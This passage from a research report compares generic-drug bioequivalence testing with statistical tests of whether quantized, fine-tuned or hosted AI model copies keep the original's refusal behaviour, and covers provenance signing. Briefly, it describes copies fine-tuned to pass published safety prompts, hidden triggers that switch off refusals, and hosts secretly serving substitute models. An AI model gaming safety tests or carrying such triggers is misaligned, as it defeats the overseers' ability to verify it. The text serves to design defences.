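The public part of the market would be easier to survey than a medicine market. A hub can list its repositories and their download counts, so researchers can draw copies at random, with each copy's chance of selection proportional to its downloads. The share of draws that fail then estimates the share of downloads that are poor copies, without further weighting. If the true figure is near 5%, about 460 draws would measure it to within two percentage points. Fewer tests would be needed because a popular file might be drawn dozens of times but would need testing only once.

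A survey of poor copies would have to list individual files rather than repositories, since one repository may hold a 2-bit copy that fails and an 8-bit copy that passes. Surveyors would also need each file's download count and would have to run the file with the template and settings its users have. The list would need to cover more than one hub, as well as the built-in libraries of popular apps.

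Informal copies are much harder to cover. Mystery shoppers could buy phones with a model already installed, or ask a repair shop to add one. Surveyors could also start with users, as researchers did in *Variation in Price of Cardiovascular and Diabetes Medicine in Indonesia*. They used a household census, in which people at high risk of heart disease had reported their medicines, along with pharmacy and sales data, to decide which products to buy and where. For models, interviewers could visit a random sample of households and, with permission, copy the model file from each phone for testing, because many owners will not know the model's name. This would also give national figures, which worldwide download counts cannot. If an assistant runs on a company's server, surveyors could only send it test requests.

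Even a careful survey may not persuade everyone. According to *Making intersectoral stakeholder engagement in medicine quality research work*, Indonesia's regulator kept questioning a national estimate based on only five medicines, even though the estimate was close to the regulator's own figure. A survey of five model families would invite the same objection. It would also go out of date sooner than a medicine survey, and regulators would have to repeat it, because new models can replace old ones within months.

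No survey of derivative models appears to meet these conditions, so there is not yet even a rough equivalent for models of the one-in-ten figure. Patodiya's test of 305 files in Ollama's library covered nearly everything that met its criteria, but it measured coding ability rather than refusals. Han and Takahashi tested the refusals of models that other people had published, but chose the models by hand. Many other experiments used copies that the researchers had made themselves.

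## How bioequivalence testing of generic drugs works

Market surveys find poor medicines only after people have started buying them. Regulators therefore ask makers of generic drugs for evidence of bioequivalence before a product goes on sale, to keep poor copies off the market. Much of the published record on how well this works comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### What a generic maker has to prove

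Since 1984, US law has let generic makers file a shorter application that relies on the originator's trials in patients. Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009) explain the assumption behind this in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*: if an ingredient is safe and effective once it is in the blood, any product that delivers it there at the same rate and to the same extent should have the same effect. The generic maker therefore has to prove only that its product is the same as the original. In 2008, generics made up 69% of US prescriptions but 16% of spending on them.

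A generic has the same active ingredient and strength as the original, but its fillers and coating may differ, which can change how much of the drug the body absorbs and how fast. A chemical test of the tablet is therefore usually not enough, and the maker has to measure the drug in people's blood. The maker must also meet the same manufacturing standards as the original manufacturer, and inspectors check this separately.

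### A standard study

FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) sets out the usual design for studies supporting an ANDA, the shorter application. The company recruits at least 12 healthy adults, and typically 24 to 36. Each volunteer takes a single dose of each product, in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. Volunteers usually fast overnight before each dose, and staff then take 12 to 18 blood samples to track how the drug level rises and falls.

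Because everyone takes both products, the study compares each volunteer's results on one with their results on the other. A person who breaks down the drug slowly will do so with both tablets, which favours neither product. The order is random so that a general change between the two visits is not mistaken for a difference between the tablets.

The researchers plot the drug level over time and take two main measurements: total exposure, which is the area under the curve (AUC), and the peak level (Cmax). A generic has to match on both, because two tablets could deliver the same total while one causes a sharp peak with more side effects and the other never reaches an effective level.

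The analysis uses ratios and logarithms because the quantities that determine exposure multiply together:

AUC = (fraction absorbed × dose) ÷ (volume of distribution × elimination rate)

The volume of distribution describes how widely the drug spreads through the body. Like the elimination rate, it depends mainly on the volunteer rather than the tablet, so if the dose is the same, dividing one AUC by the other leaves roughly the ratio of the fractions absorbed, which the study is meant to compare. Taking logarithms turns this division into subtraction, which suits standard statistical methods.

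Using logarithms also treats the two products evenly. Suppose one volunteer's exposure from the generic is 80% of that from the original, and another's is 125%. These differences are equal and opposite, because in the second volunteer the original delivers 80% as much as the generic. An ordinary average of the two ratios is 102.5%, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean ratio, which is 100%.

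### The 80–125% rule

The measured ratio is an estimate, since another group of volunteers would give a slightly different one. Researchers therefore calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of values for the true ratio that fit the data reasonably well. The generic passes only if the intervals for AUC and Cmax both lie entirely between 80% and 125%.

The rule combines two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a generic that delivers 20% less than the original, and the other whether they rule out an original that delivers 20% less than the generic. The second limit is 125% as a ratio of generic to original, because 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Each test allows a 5% risk of error, so the interval is 90% rather than 95%. A generic whose true ratio is exactly 80% has less than a 5% chance of passing.

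FDA's experts chose the 20% figure by medical judgement rather than statistical calculation. They decided that, for most drugs, a difference of that size in blood levels would not matter to patients.

FDA originally used an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the two products are the same unless the data show a difference. A good generic could fail because a very precise study detected a trivial difference. A generic could also pass because noisy data hid a large difference, so a company could benefit from running a small, careless study. FDA later also required that studies be able to detect a 20% difference, but under that rule drugs with highly variable blood levels could fail however closely the products matched. The two one-sided tests solve the original problem by assuming that the products differ unless the company proves otherwise.

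The table compares the two approaches. The first two cases are invented, and the third is the AUC result for a metronidazole generic that Hammami, De Padua and colleagues tested in *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence* (2017).

| Ratio of generic to original | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference from 100%? | Equivalent under the 80–125% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88–103% | No | Yes |
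| 92% | 78–108% | No | No |
| 109% | 106–111% | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, the study found no significant difference, but the generic still fails because the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 78%. This does not prove the product is bad. If the company repeated the study with twice as many volunteers and got the same ratio, the interval would narrow to about 82–103% and the generic would pass. The metronidazole generic differs from the original, but the study measured the difference precisely enough to show it is small.

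### Why generics cannot differ by 45%

The confidence interval for the ratio of a generic's average blood levels to the original's must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. If the measured ratio were 80%, about half the interval would lie below the limit and the generic would fail. Davit and colleagues cite an estimate that products are unlikely to pass if their averages differ by more than 12 or 13%. The rule is often misread as allowing a generic's blood levels to be anywhere from 20% below to 25% above the original's. *Bioequivalence, Drugs with Narrow Therapeutic Index and the Phenomenon of Biocreep* (Gozzo, Caraci and Drago, 2022), an otherwise useful review, repeats this mistake.

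The 80% to 125% limits apply to drug levels in the blood, not to the amount of drug in a tablet, as some people assume. The generic must have the same labelled strength as the original. FDA recommends that the measured drug content of the two products differ by no more than 5% in the batches used for the study.

### The record of approved generics

Davit and colleagues reviewed 2,070 studies of generics that FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. On average, generics differed from the original by 3.56% in AUC and 4.35% in Cmax. The difference in AUC was under 10% in nearly 98% of studies. The most extreme generic-to-original ratios were 86% and 116% for AUC, and 83% and 118% for Cmax.

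The review included only studies that had passed, so it could not have found a generic outside the limits. It shows that products that pass are usually much closer to the original than the limits require, but not how many failed attempts came before. Until July 2009, companies did not have to submit their failed studies. They now have to submit every study of the formulation they want to sell and explain any failures.

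Hammami and colleagues ran a stronger check by testing generics already on sale in Saudi Arabia. They bought three randomly chosen generics of each of 14 common drugs from Riyadh pharmacies and ran new studies with 700 volunteers. All 42 generics passed on AUC, but four narrowly failed on Cmax, with the lower ends of their confidence intervals between 78% and just over 79%.

Even those four failures may not reflect real differences between products. In a separate study, the original brand of ibuprofen failed the Cmax test when researchers compared it with itself. The Saudi results cover only ordinary tablets and capsules, and they include no drugs with a narrow safe range. Saudi Arabia also requires bioequivalence studies before registration, so the results do not show what would happen without that requirement.

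Similar blood levels are useful evidence only if patients also fare equally well. *Clinical Equivalence of Generic and Brand-Name Drugs Used in Cardiovascular Disease* (Kesselheim et al., 2008) reviewed 47 studies of heart and blood pressure drugs. The pooled difference between brand-name and generic drugs was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.08. That interval rules out all but a small average advantage for either kind of drug, which is better evidence than merely failing to find a difference. Even so, 23 of the 43 editorials included in the review were negative about switching patients to generics.

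A later meta-analysis, *Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases*, reached the same conclusion but found weaknesses in the evidence. Many trials used healthy volunteers, and very few followed patients for more than three months or measured outcomes such as heart attacks. Studies of health records cover longer periods and far more people. One study cited by Gozzo and colleagues used data on more than 3.5 million patients and found similar outcomes with generic and brand-name drugs for conditions including diabetes, high blood pressure and osteoporosis. However, such studies are less reliable than trials at separating a drug's effect from the effects of differences between the people who take it.

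### What an average can hide

The standard test compares average results, which can match even when individual results vary widely. In the Saudi studies, 32% of individual Cmax ratios differed from 1 by more than 25%. Most of that variation probably came from the volunteers rather than the tablets. When the researchers compared the original brand of each of three drugs (cephalexin, ibuprofen and paracetamol) with itself, 25% to 45% of individual ratios also differed from 1 by that much.

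AUC and Cmax are also poor measures of how quickly a drug starts to enter the blood. Hammami and colleagues measured exposure up to the time when the original reached its peak, and two-thirds of the generics failed to match the original on that measure, but again the original brands varied about as much when compared with themselves. For drugs whose early effect matters, FDA can require an extra test of exposure over a set part of the curve.

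### A generic approved on data from a lower dose

The best-known failure of the US system involved bupropion, an antidepressant sold as Wellbutrin XL in slow-release tablets of 150 and 300 mg. FDA approved five generic versions of the 300 mg tablet without requiring a study of any of them. It assumed that the companies' test results for their 150 mg tablets would also hold for the higher strength. This approach followed FDA's guidance at the time, according to its *Bioequivalence Studies* update on *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg* (2013).

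One of these generics was Budeprion XL 300 mg, which Impax made and Teva sold. Soon after its approval in December 2006, patients who had switched from the brand began to report that it worked less well. FDA received 85 reports in the first half of 2007, mostly about a loss of effect. After a review, it reaffirmed that the two products were equivalent (Citeline's *Teva’s generic Wellbutrin XL equivalence validated*).

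As complaints continued, FDA asked the companies to test the 300 mg tablet in patients who had reported problems. They stopped the study in late 2011 because they could not recruit enough patients. FDA had decided in 2010 to sponsor its own study in 24 healthy volunteers. Its results, in August 2012, showed that the tablet did not match the brand in either the rate or the extent of release. The companies stopped shipping the tablet that autumn, almost six years after approval.

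FDA also asked the makers of the other four generics to test their 300 mg tablets. Three passed, but Watson's did not, and the company agreed to withdraw it. So two of the five approved generics failed to show equivalence when tested at the strength patients were taking.

Barbara Davit, then FDA's director of bioequivalence for generics, told reporters that extrapolating from the lower strength had seemed acceptable given the information available (Medical Xpress (2012)). FDA changed its recommendations for these products (Woodcock, Khan and Yu (2012), *Withdrawal of Generic Budeprion for Nonbioequivalence*). The ordinary test was enough to expose the fault in a study of 24 people. The mistake was to apply the lower strength's result to a higher strength that nobody had tested.

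The FDA now generally advises companies to test the highest strength they plan to sell. It can still extrapolate from that strength and waive studies of other strengths of ordinary tablets if their ingredients are in similar proportions and they dissolve satisfactorily in laboratory tests.

### Stricter limits for drugs with a narrow safe range

A 20% difference can be too large for some drugs. Too much warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause bleeding, and too little can let clots form. Many regulators narrow the limits for such drugs to 90–111%, according to Gozzo and colleagues. The first generic in the table, with an interval of 88–103%, would fail under those limits.

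FDA instead adjusts the limits to how much the original's blood levels vary when the same person takes it more than once. To measure this, each volunteer takes both products twice. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, gives the formula, in which *s* is the original's standard deviation within one person on the log scale:

largest allowed difference in log averages = ln(1 ÷ 0.9) × *s* ÷ 0.10

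If *s* is 0.10, meaning the original varies by about 10%, the limits are 90–111%. If the original varies by only 5%, they tighten to about 95–105%. The generic must also pass the usual 80–125% test, and the study must show that the generic's variation within a person is less than 2.5 times the original's. Without this limit on variation, a generic that delivered too much one day and too little the next could pass on its average.

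FDA uses similar reasoning to widen the limits for drugs whose levels vary by 30% or more within the same person. Trials found the original safe and effective despite this variation, so a somewhat larger difference between products should be tolerable. The measured ratio itself must still lie between 80% and 125%. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2001, covers the methods for both groups of drugs.

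Doctors and regulators still disagree about whether the stricter limits are enough. All five warfarin trials in the review by Kesselheim and colleagues reported clinical equivalence. But the UK regulator advises against switching patients between versions of some epilepsy drugs, including phenytoin and carbamazepine, because a small change in blood levels could bring back seizures.

### Two generics that match the original but not each other

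Regulators compare each generic with the original, not with other generics. A generic with a ratio of 0.90 to the original and another with a ratio of 1.15 could both pass if their studies were precise enough. But 1.15 ÷ 0.90 is about 1.28, so a patient who switches from the first to the second gets about 28% more of the drug. The two would fail the standard test if compared directly. Gozzo and colleagues call this problem "biocreep".

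Hammami and colleagues found two ibuprofen generics that each passed when compared with the original but were not shown to be equivalent to each other. The first had a peak level 113% of the original's (interval 104–122%), and the second had a peak 89% of the original's (83–96%). Compared directly, the first generic's peak was 126% of the second's (117–137%), and that interval extends above the 125% limit.

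Such cases were rare in the Saudi studies. Of 42 direct comparisons between generics, one failed on Cmax and another on AUC. They appeared more common in an earlier analysis. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations* used 120 existing studies to compare generics indirectly and, according to Hammami and colleagues, showed equivalence in 90% of comparisons for AUC and 87% for Cmax.

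Comparing every generic with the same reference limits how much generics can differ from one another. FDA generally names one product that all companies must use in their studies, according to FDA's *Orange Book Preface*. If the original leaves the market for reasons other than safety or effectiveness, FDA may choose an equivalent generic as the new reference.

Without a fixed reference, small differences could build up from copy to copy. If each new generic delivered 95% as much of the drug as the one before it, every copy could pass a test against its predecessor, but the fifth would deliver only 77% as much as the original. Derivative models could drift in the same way if testers compared each one only with the copy it came from.

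## Testing whether a copy is equivalent to the original

In a bioequivalence study adapted to AI models, testers give the original and its copy the same prompts, and the copy passes only if the data rule out a meaningful loss of safety. Kaya's comparison of 4-bit copies with their originals already has the main parts of such a study: a margin fixed in advance, paired prompts, a control copy and human checks on the automated judge.

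### Choosing what to measure

A safety study needs more measurements than the two main ones in a bioequivalence study, because a copy can match the original on one behaviour and do worse on another. The table lists a minimum set for a chat model that people will use for health questions.

| Outcome | Prompts | What counts against the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests, some plain and some worded as jailbreaks | It helps more often than the original |
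| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound alarming | It declines more often |
| Bias | Questions with too little information to answer, and open-ended writing | It relies on stereotypes more often |
| Local languages | Similar requests in each language that users speak | Any of the losses above |
| Domain risks | Conversations about doses and symptoms | It gives dangerous advice or drops a correct assessment more often |

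The set includes over-refusal because a copy that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Each outcome also needs to be judged separately rather than combined into one score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and estimated the reliability of a single combined score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval around that estimate ran from 0 to 0.88, which Gringras considers too uncertain a basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

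The average for one outcome can also hide a problem in a single category of request. Suppose 40 of 400 harmful requests concern self-harm. If a copy complied with ten of those 40 that the original refused, and otherwise behaved exactly like the original, its overall compliance rate would be only 2.5 percentage points higher. It would pass a test with a 5-point margin, so testers need to check the most serious categories separately.

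Prompt format also affects measured safety. When Gringras put the same questions to models in multiple-choice and open-ended form, safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks. The copy and the original therefore need to be tested in the same format, preferably the one that users will use.

### Fixing the margin in advance

Kaya counted a copy as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the change in the rate of harmful replies lay entirely within 5 percentage points of zero. Gringras used a margin of 2 points to compare models running alone with the same models inside larger software systems.

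Neither margin has the kind of support behind FDA's 20% limit. FDA's experts could draw on clinical experience of how blood levels affect patients, but nobody knows how many injuries result from a 5-point fall in refusals. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing a margin on something practical, such as a known level of noise, rather than a round number.

Testers also have to choose the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough for the copy to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from its own results and describes them as limits on how large an effect could be, not as evidence of equivalence.

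One margin will not suit every outcome. If the original complies with 1% of requests for help with poisoning and the copy with 4%, the rise is only 3 percentage points, but the copy complies four times as often. Severe harms need tighter margins, as do drugs with a narrow safe range.

Testers may decide that only a rise in harmful compliance matters. They can then use a non-inferiority test, which a copy passes if it is no worse than the original. Kaya's 4-bit Llama copy would pass this test because it complied with fewer jailbreaks than its original. It would still fail on over-refusal, because its refusals of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks rose by 5.7 points.

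### Paired prompts and a control copy

Testers should give the original and the copy the same prompts, because some prompts are much easier to refuse than others. They should run the copy exactly as its users receive it, so that a faulty chat template or a missing system prompt counts against it.

Comparing individual answers is a poor way to test whether a copy is equivalent to the original. Kaya's 8-bit copies should behave almost identically to their originals, yet only 7 to 35% of their replies matched the originals' exactly, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. These changes in verdict largely cancelled out, so the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points.

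The 8-bit copy is a control. If it fails the equivalence test, the study is too small or set up wrongly, and a failure by the 4-bit copy means little. The Saudi researchers had a similar problem when the original brand of ibuprofen failed a comparison with itself.

Kaya removed chance from the replies by making the models choose the most likely word at each step, but most apps add some randomness. When Fraser and colleagues ran the same model five times on 440 harmful requests with randomness switched on, the scores varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions, and fine-tuned models varied more than their originals. Testers can reduce this noise by collecting several replies to each prompt and averaging the scores. However, five replies to one prompt cover only one kind of request, so testers still need additional prompts.

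### A worked example

Suppose testers send 400 harmful requests to an original and its copy and use a margin of 5 points. The table shows the number of requests in each combination.

| | Copy complies | Copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original complies | 38 | 22 |
| Original refuses | 30 | 310 |

The original complied with 60 requests (15%) and the copy with 68 (17%). Only the 52 requests on which the models differed affect the estimated shift:

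shift = (30 − 22) ÷ 400 = 2.0 points

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate, also depends mainly on those 52 requests:

standard error = √(30 + 22 − (30 − 22)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 7.2 ÷ 400 = 1.8 points

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it runs from about −1.0 to 5.0. The upper end is 4.96 before rounding, so the copy narrowly passes. The next table shows how easily that result changes.

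| Study | Interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 400 paired prompts, 90% interval | −1.0 to 5.0 | Pass |
| 200 paired prompts with the same rates | −2.2 to 6.2 | Fail |
| 400 different prompts for each model | −2.3 to 6.3 | Fail |
| 400 paired prompts, 95% interval | −1.5 to 5.5 | Fail |

As with generic drugs, failing the test means only that the data cannot rule out a rise of more than 5 points, not that the copy is unsafe. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter than Kaya's 90% interval. The 90% interval matches the two one-sided tests that drug regulators use.

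The same formula gives the required sample size. If a copy's true rate equals the original's and the two models differ on 13% of prompts, as here, a study needs about 450 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the copy. With a margin of 2 points, it needs about 2,800.

A copy also has to pass on every outcome. If an equivalent copy has an independent 80% chance of passing on each of five outcomes, it passes all five only about a third of the time. Raising each chance to 95% takes about 700 prompts per outcome, and the copy then passes all five about 77% of the time.

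### Failures too rare to show up

A small test can miss a rare failure. By the "rule of three", if a copy doesn't fail in any of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For example, a copy that passes all 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. A copy with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 300, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

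If users sent that copy 50,000 similar requests a year, it could give 500 harmful answers. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the limit would still apply only to requests like those tested. For the most serious harms, testers may do better to try many variations of a few dangerous requests. This is more likely to find a failure, but it does not show how common failures are.

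### Checking the automated judge against people

Tests can produce tens of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so a second model usually judges them. Counting typical refusal phrases takes less computing but is less reliable. Gringras found that using phrase counts instead would have changed four of five exploratory findings and reversed some of them.

Kaya's judge could also label a reply incoherent. This is particularly useful for fine-tuned copies, because judges can misclassify incoherent replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety, and suggest rewriting the test prompts in the format the copy learned during fine-tuning.

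To check the judge, Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand without knowing which model had written which. The sample included every pair in which the judge had given the two replies different verdicts, because those pairs determine the shift. For each model, it also included 25 random pairs in which the judge had called both replies harmful and 25 in which it had called neither harmful.

The judge agreed with the hand labels on 78 to 90% of replies, depending on the model. For Qwen 2.5, it found harm in 21% of replies, while the hand labels implied 38%. A length limit cut off many of the disputed replies just as the model began to comply, so testers should let replies run longer.

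The verdicts also depended on whether the judge's labels or human labels were used. When Kaya started each reply with a few compliant words, the 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 passed the 5-point test with the judge's labels, but the results for both were inconclusive with human labels. For Llama, the interval based on human labels ran from −9.1 to 10.7 points.

That interval is so wide because only 25 labelled pairs represented the 338 pairs that the judge rated harmless. Each labelled pair stood for about 14 pairs, so a single label that differed from the judge's rating could move the estimated shift by 2.4 points. A laboratory that wants to confirm equivalence with human labels would have to label many more of the pairs that the judge rates harmless.

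Using a second AI judge is cheaper than having people check the labels. Kadadekar had one relabel 11,470 answers for about $25. The two judges agreed on 90% of the answers overall, but on only 74% of those that tested truthfulness. The new labels didn't change the category of any dangerous copy. But two AI judges can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace a human check.

### Why the original has to be the reference

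A copy can match the model it was made from and still be much less safe than the original. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama into a clinical assistant, its refusal rate on one benchmark fell by about 30 points. A quantized copy of that assistant with no further loss would be equivalent to its parent but still about 30 points below the original Llama.

Small losses can also build up along a chain of copies, as they could among generic drugs if they were not all compared with a fixed reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* similarly notes that its results do not rule out small effects that accumulate over repeated rounds of processing.

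Comparing the copy with its immediate parent as well as the original can show which modification reduced safety, but only the comparison with the original should determine whether the copy passes. If a merged model descends from two different originals, the safer one is the more cautious reference.

### A cheap first screen

If a quick check could pick out suspicious copies, fully testing every copy would waste effort. Kadadekar noticed that copies that refused less often than the original also gave longer refusals with more varied openings when they did refuse.

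Kadadekar's index combines four measures of this change: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of different openings, how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings, and the average length of the refusals. Testers still have to run a set of harmful prompts through both models, about 100 in this study, but a simple program can then calculate the index. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk. The worst copy, a GPTQ version of the smallest Llama, scored 0.43.

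The index put 23 of 45 compressed copies in the low-risk group and flagged the other 22 for full testing. Those 22 included all nine fluent copies that had lost refusals and one borderline case. But these ten cases are a small sample, so the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar also chose the cut-offs using the same 45 copies.

Laboratories would have to recalibrate the index before using it on models with 13 billion weights or more, on long conversations or in languages other than English. The study covered only quantized copies, and the index might flag harmless changes in fine-tuned copies because fine-tuning often changes a model's style on purpose. Kadadekar looked for outside data to test the index on, but found no public collection of full replies from compressed copies of the same model. Laboratories can postpone a full test if a copy scores low, but Kadadekar stresses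 that a low score does not certify the copy as safe.

### Existing tests of hosted models

The closest existing practice is testing companies that host open-weight models and charge for access. A host can save money by running a compressed copy or a cheaper model under the advertised name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared hosts' replies with reference replies from the weights that Meta had released. It tested whether the hosts' replies differed from the reference replies more than the reference replies differed among themselves. Eleven of 31 Llama services failed, and each audit cost less than $1.

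Like the significance tests that FDA abandoned for generics, this test may miss a large change if the study is small. It also detects differences whether or not they affect safety.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with part of this problem by allowing for settings that honest hosts choose differently, such as the amount of randomness. Its test measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the named model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the replies, and counts those that still look unusual. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 7% of the time. When a host secretly sent a tenth of its requests to another model, the test detected this with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. An audit cost less than $0.16 in access fees.

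Compression is harder to detect. None of the 26 services was known to use 4-bit weights. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether a 4-bit copy sold as a 16-bit model can be detected depends on the model and the test prompts. *Token Arena* (2026) scores hosts by how closely their output matches that of the developer's own service, and labels those scoring below 95 out of 100 "quantized or modified". But a high score would not prove that refusals are intact, as Kaya's Llama with half-sized rounding errors showed.

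Unlike a downloaded file, a hosted model can be changed by the reseller at any time, so passing a test once does not show that the service will stay the same. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Real Money, Fake Models*, which audited three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. These resellers attract customers who cannot afford or reach the official services. Eleven of 24 services failed an identity check. Some gave much more harmful answers than the official version, and others gave less harmful ones.

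Some developers test the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, released a test after noticing that Kimi K2 performed differently across hosts, according to its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the model's calls to outside software tools with those made on Moonshot's own service. Honest hosts can also fail the test. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes getting results very different from Moonshot's on a first attempt to run the model with vLLM, a common program for serving models.

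A newer version has six checks, which cover settings, image input, long answers, tool use and programming. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd scores users reported to incorrect decoding settings, which control how a model chooses words. Moonshot gives hosts early access to models so that they can fix such errors before release, and it plans to publish a table of results.

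None of the six checks measures refusals or harmful answers. Adding checks for these would be fairly simple, because Moonshot already has the reference model, the test software and contact with the hosts. However, Moonshot also sells access to its own models, so it competes with the hosts it tests. Generic drug makers avoid this conflict because their products don't depend on a test run by the original manufacturer.

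### Where the comparison with bioequivalence fails

No known small set of measurements can stand in for tests of a model's safety, in the way that two blood measurements can stand in for most of what a tablet does. The internal signal associated with refusal can't do this, since in Kaya's study it moved by similar amounts in copies whose behaviour had changed and in copies whose behaviour had not. Testers therefore have to sample the copy's behaviour, and a pass covers only the kinds of request they tried.

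A copy that passes testing may also not pass again once it is built into a new product. Gringras found that measured safety fell by 7.3 points on average when software split a task across several model calls. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with this software and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A company that builds an approved copy into such a system would need to test the finished product.

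Someone can fine-tune a modified copy on published test prompts until it refuses those and little else, so that it passes the test without being as safe as the original. Laboratories can guard against this by drawing new prompts from a private collection for each test and running both the copy and the original on them. They could publish the prompts afterwards so that others can check the result. Even new prompts would probably miss a hidden trigger, such as an unusual phrase that switches off the copy's refusals.

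Finally, an equivalence test does not show that a copy is safe if the original is unsafe. Llama 3.1 rarely gave safe replies in Korean even before quantization, so a copy of it could pass the test and still be unfit for Korean users. Regulators would therefore also need a minimum standard, such as a refusal rate that every model must reach in each language it is sold for.

### What a test would cost a small laboratory

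Computing costs are low for small models. Kadadekar generated about 1,400 safety replies per hour on a single graphics processor and judged them at about the same rate. A study with five outcomes, 700 prompts for each, and three models (the original, the copy and the control) would produce 10,500 replies. Generating and judging them at those speeds would take about 15 hours and cost roughly $12 at the $0.77 an hour that Kadadekar paid to rent a processor. Larger models and longer replies would cost more. Moonshot's full set of checks for its much larger models took about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

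Testing one file from each of the roughly 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all Hugging Face downloads would cost about half a million dollars at the small-model rate. This is a rough lower estimate, because many of those models are larger, and some handle images or speech and would need different tests.

People's time costs more than computing. Two readers who each spent a minute on every reply would need about 27 hours between them to label 800 replies, the number that Kaya labelled. Each additional language requires its own readers and someone to translate and check the prompts, and the medical conversations need a clinician. A laboratory would also have to check the judge for each model family, not just once for each language, because Kaya's judge agreed with the hand labels on 78% of one model's replies and 90% of another's.

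## Establishing where a copy came from

An equivalence test compares a copy with its original, so the tester has to know which model the original is. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60% of the models there document no parent, according to a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

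Some methods of tracing a copy require its publisher to provide a signature, a record or the settings used. Others need only the weights, or only the model's answers.

### Hashes and signatures

A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of a file, which serves as its digital fingerprint. If a copy's hash matches the published one, the copy is exact, however many people have passed it on. A mismatch shows that the file differs but not by how much, so a carefully converted file fails the check just as a tampered one does.

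Someone who replaces a file on a website may also be able to replace the hash next to it. A digital signature is harder to fake because the publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. One signature covers a list of all the files in a release, with a hash for each, so it protects the configuration files as well as the weights.

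A valid signature shows that the holder of the key published these files and that nobody has changed them since. The format also accepts keys that publishers create for themselves, so users still need a reliable way to find out whose key it is.

The developer's signature covers the full-precision files, and a volunteer who converts them can sign only the new file. Neither signature shows that the new file came from the originals. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can produce a valid signature for a tampered copy.

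Experience with ordinary software suggests that few volunteers would sign their files. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of about 400,000 code changes that people submitted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. That figure excludes changes made by bots and changes made through GitHub's website, which signs them automatically. Including both raises the share to 33%. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion changes in a much larger archive. A model hub could also sign uploads automatically, but its signature would show only which account uploaded a file.

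### Signed records of components and changes

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its parent, training data and licence. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues describe in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) how they extended an existing standard for software components to cover datasets and the intermediate products of training. If everyone who modified a model added a signed entry, a buyer could trace it back to the original. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, is about building such tamper-proof records.

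Much of the information is missing today. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automated tool to build records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The records scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and none scored above 69. About 73% gave a licence and 39% named a dataset. The part covering limitations, evaluation and ethical considerations was about 20% complete.

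Some of these gaps probably come from the tool, because three of the five fields in one category were empty in almost every record. The score also checks only whether a field is filled in, not whether its content is true, and a signature does not solve that problem. If an uploader signs a statement that a model is a plain conversion, the signature identifies who made the claim, but the model may still have had extra training.

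### Rebuilding a quantized file

Quantization is a calculation, so anyone with the same inputs can repeat it. If the result matches the published file exactly, that file is a faithful conversion of the original. Programmers already check ordinary software this way. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used operating system, came out identical when testers built them twice under different conditions.

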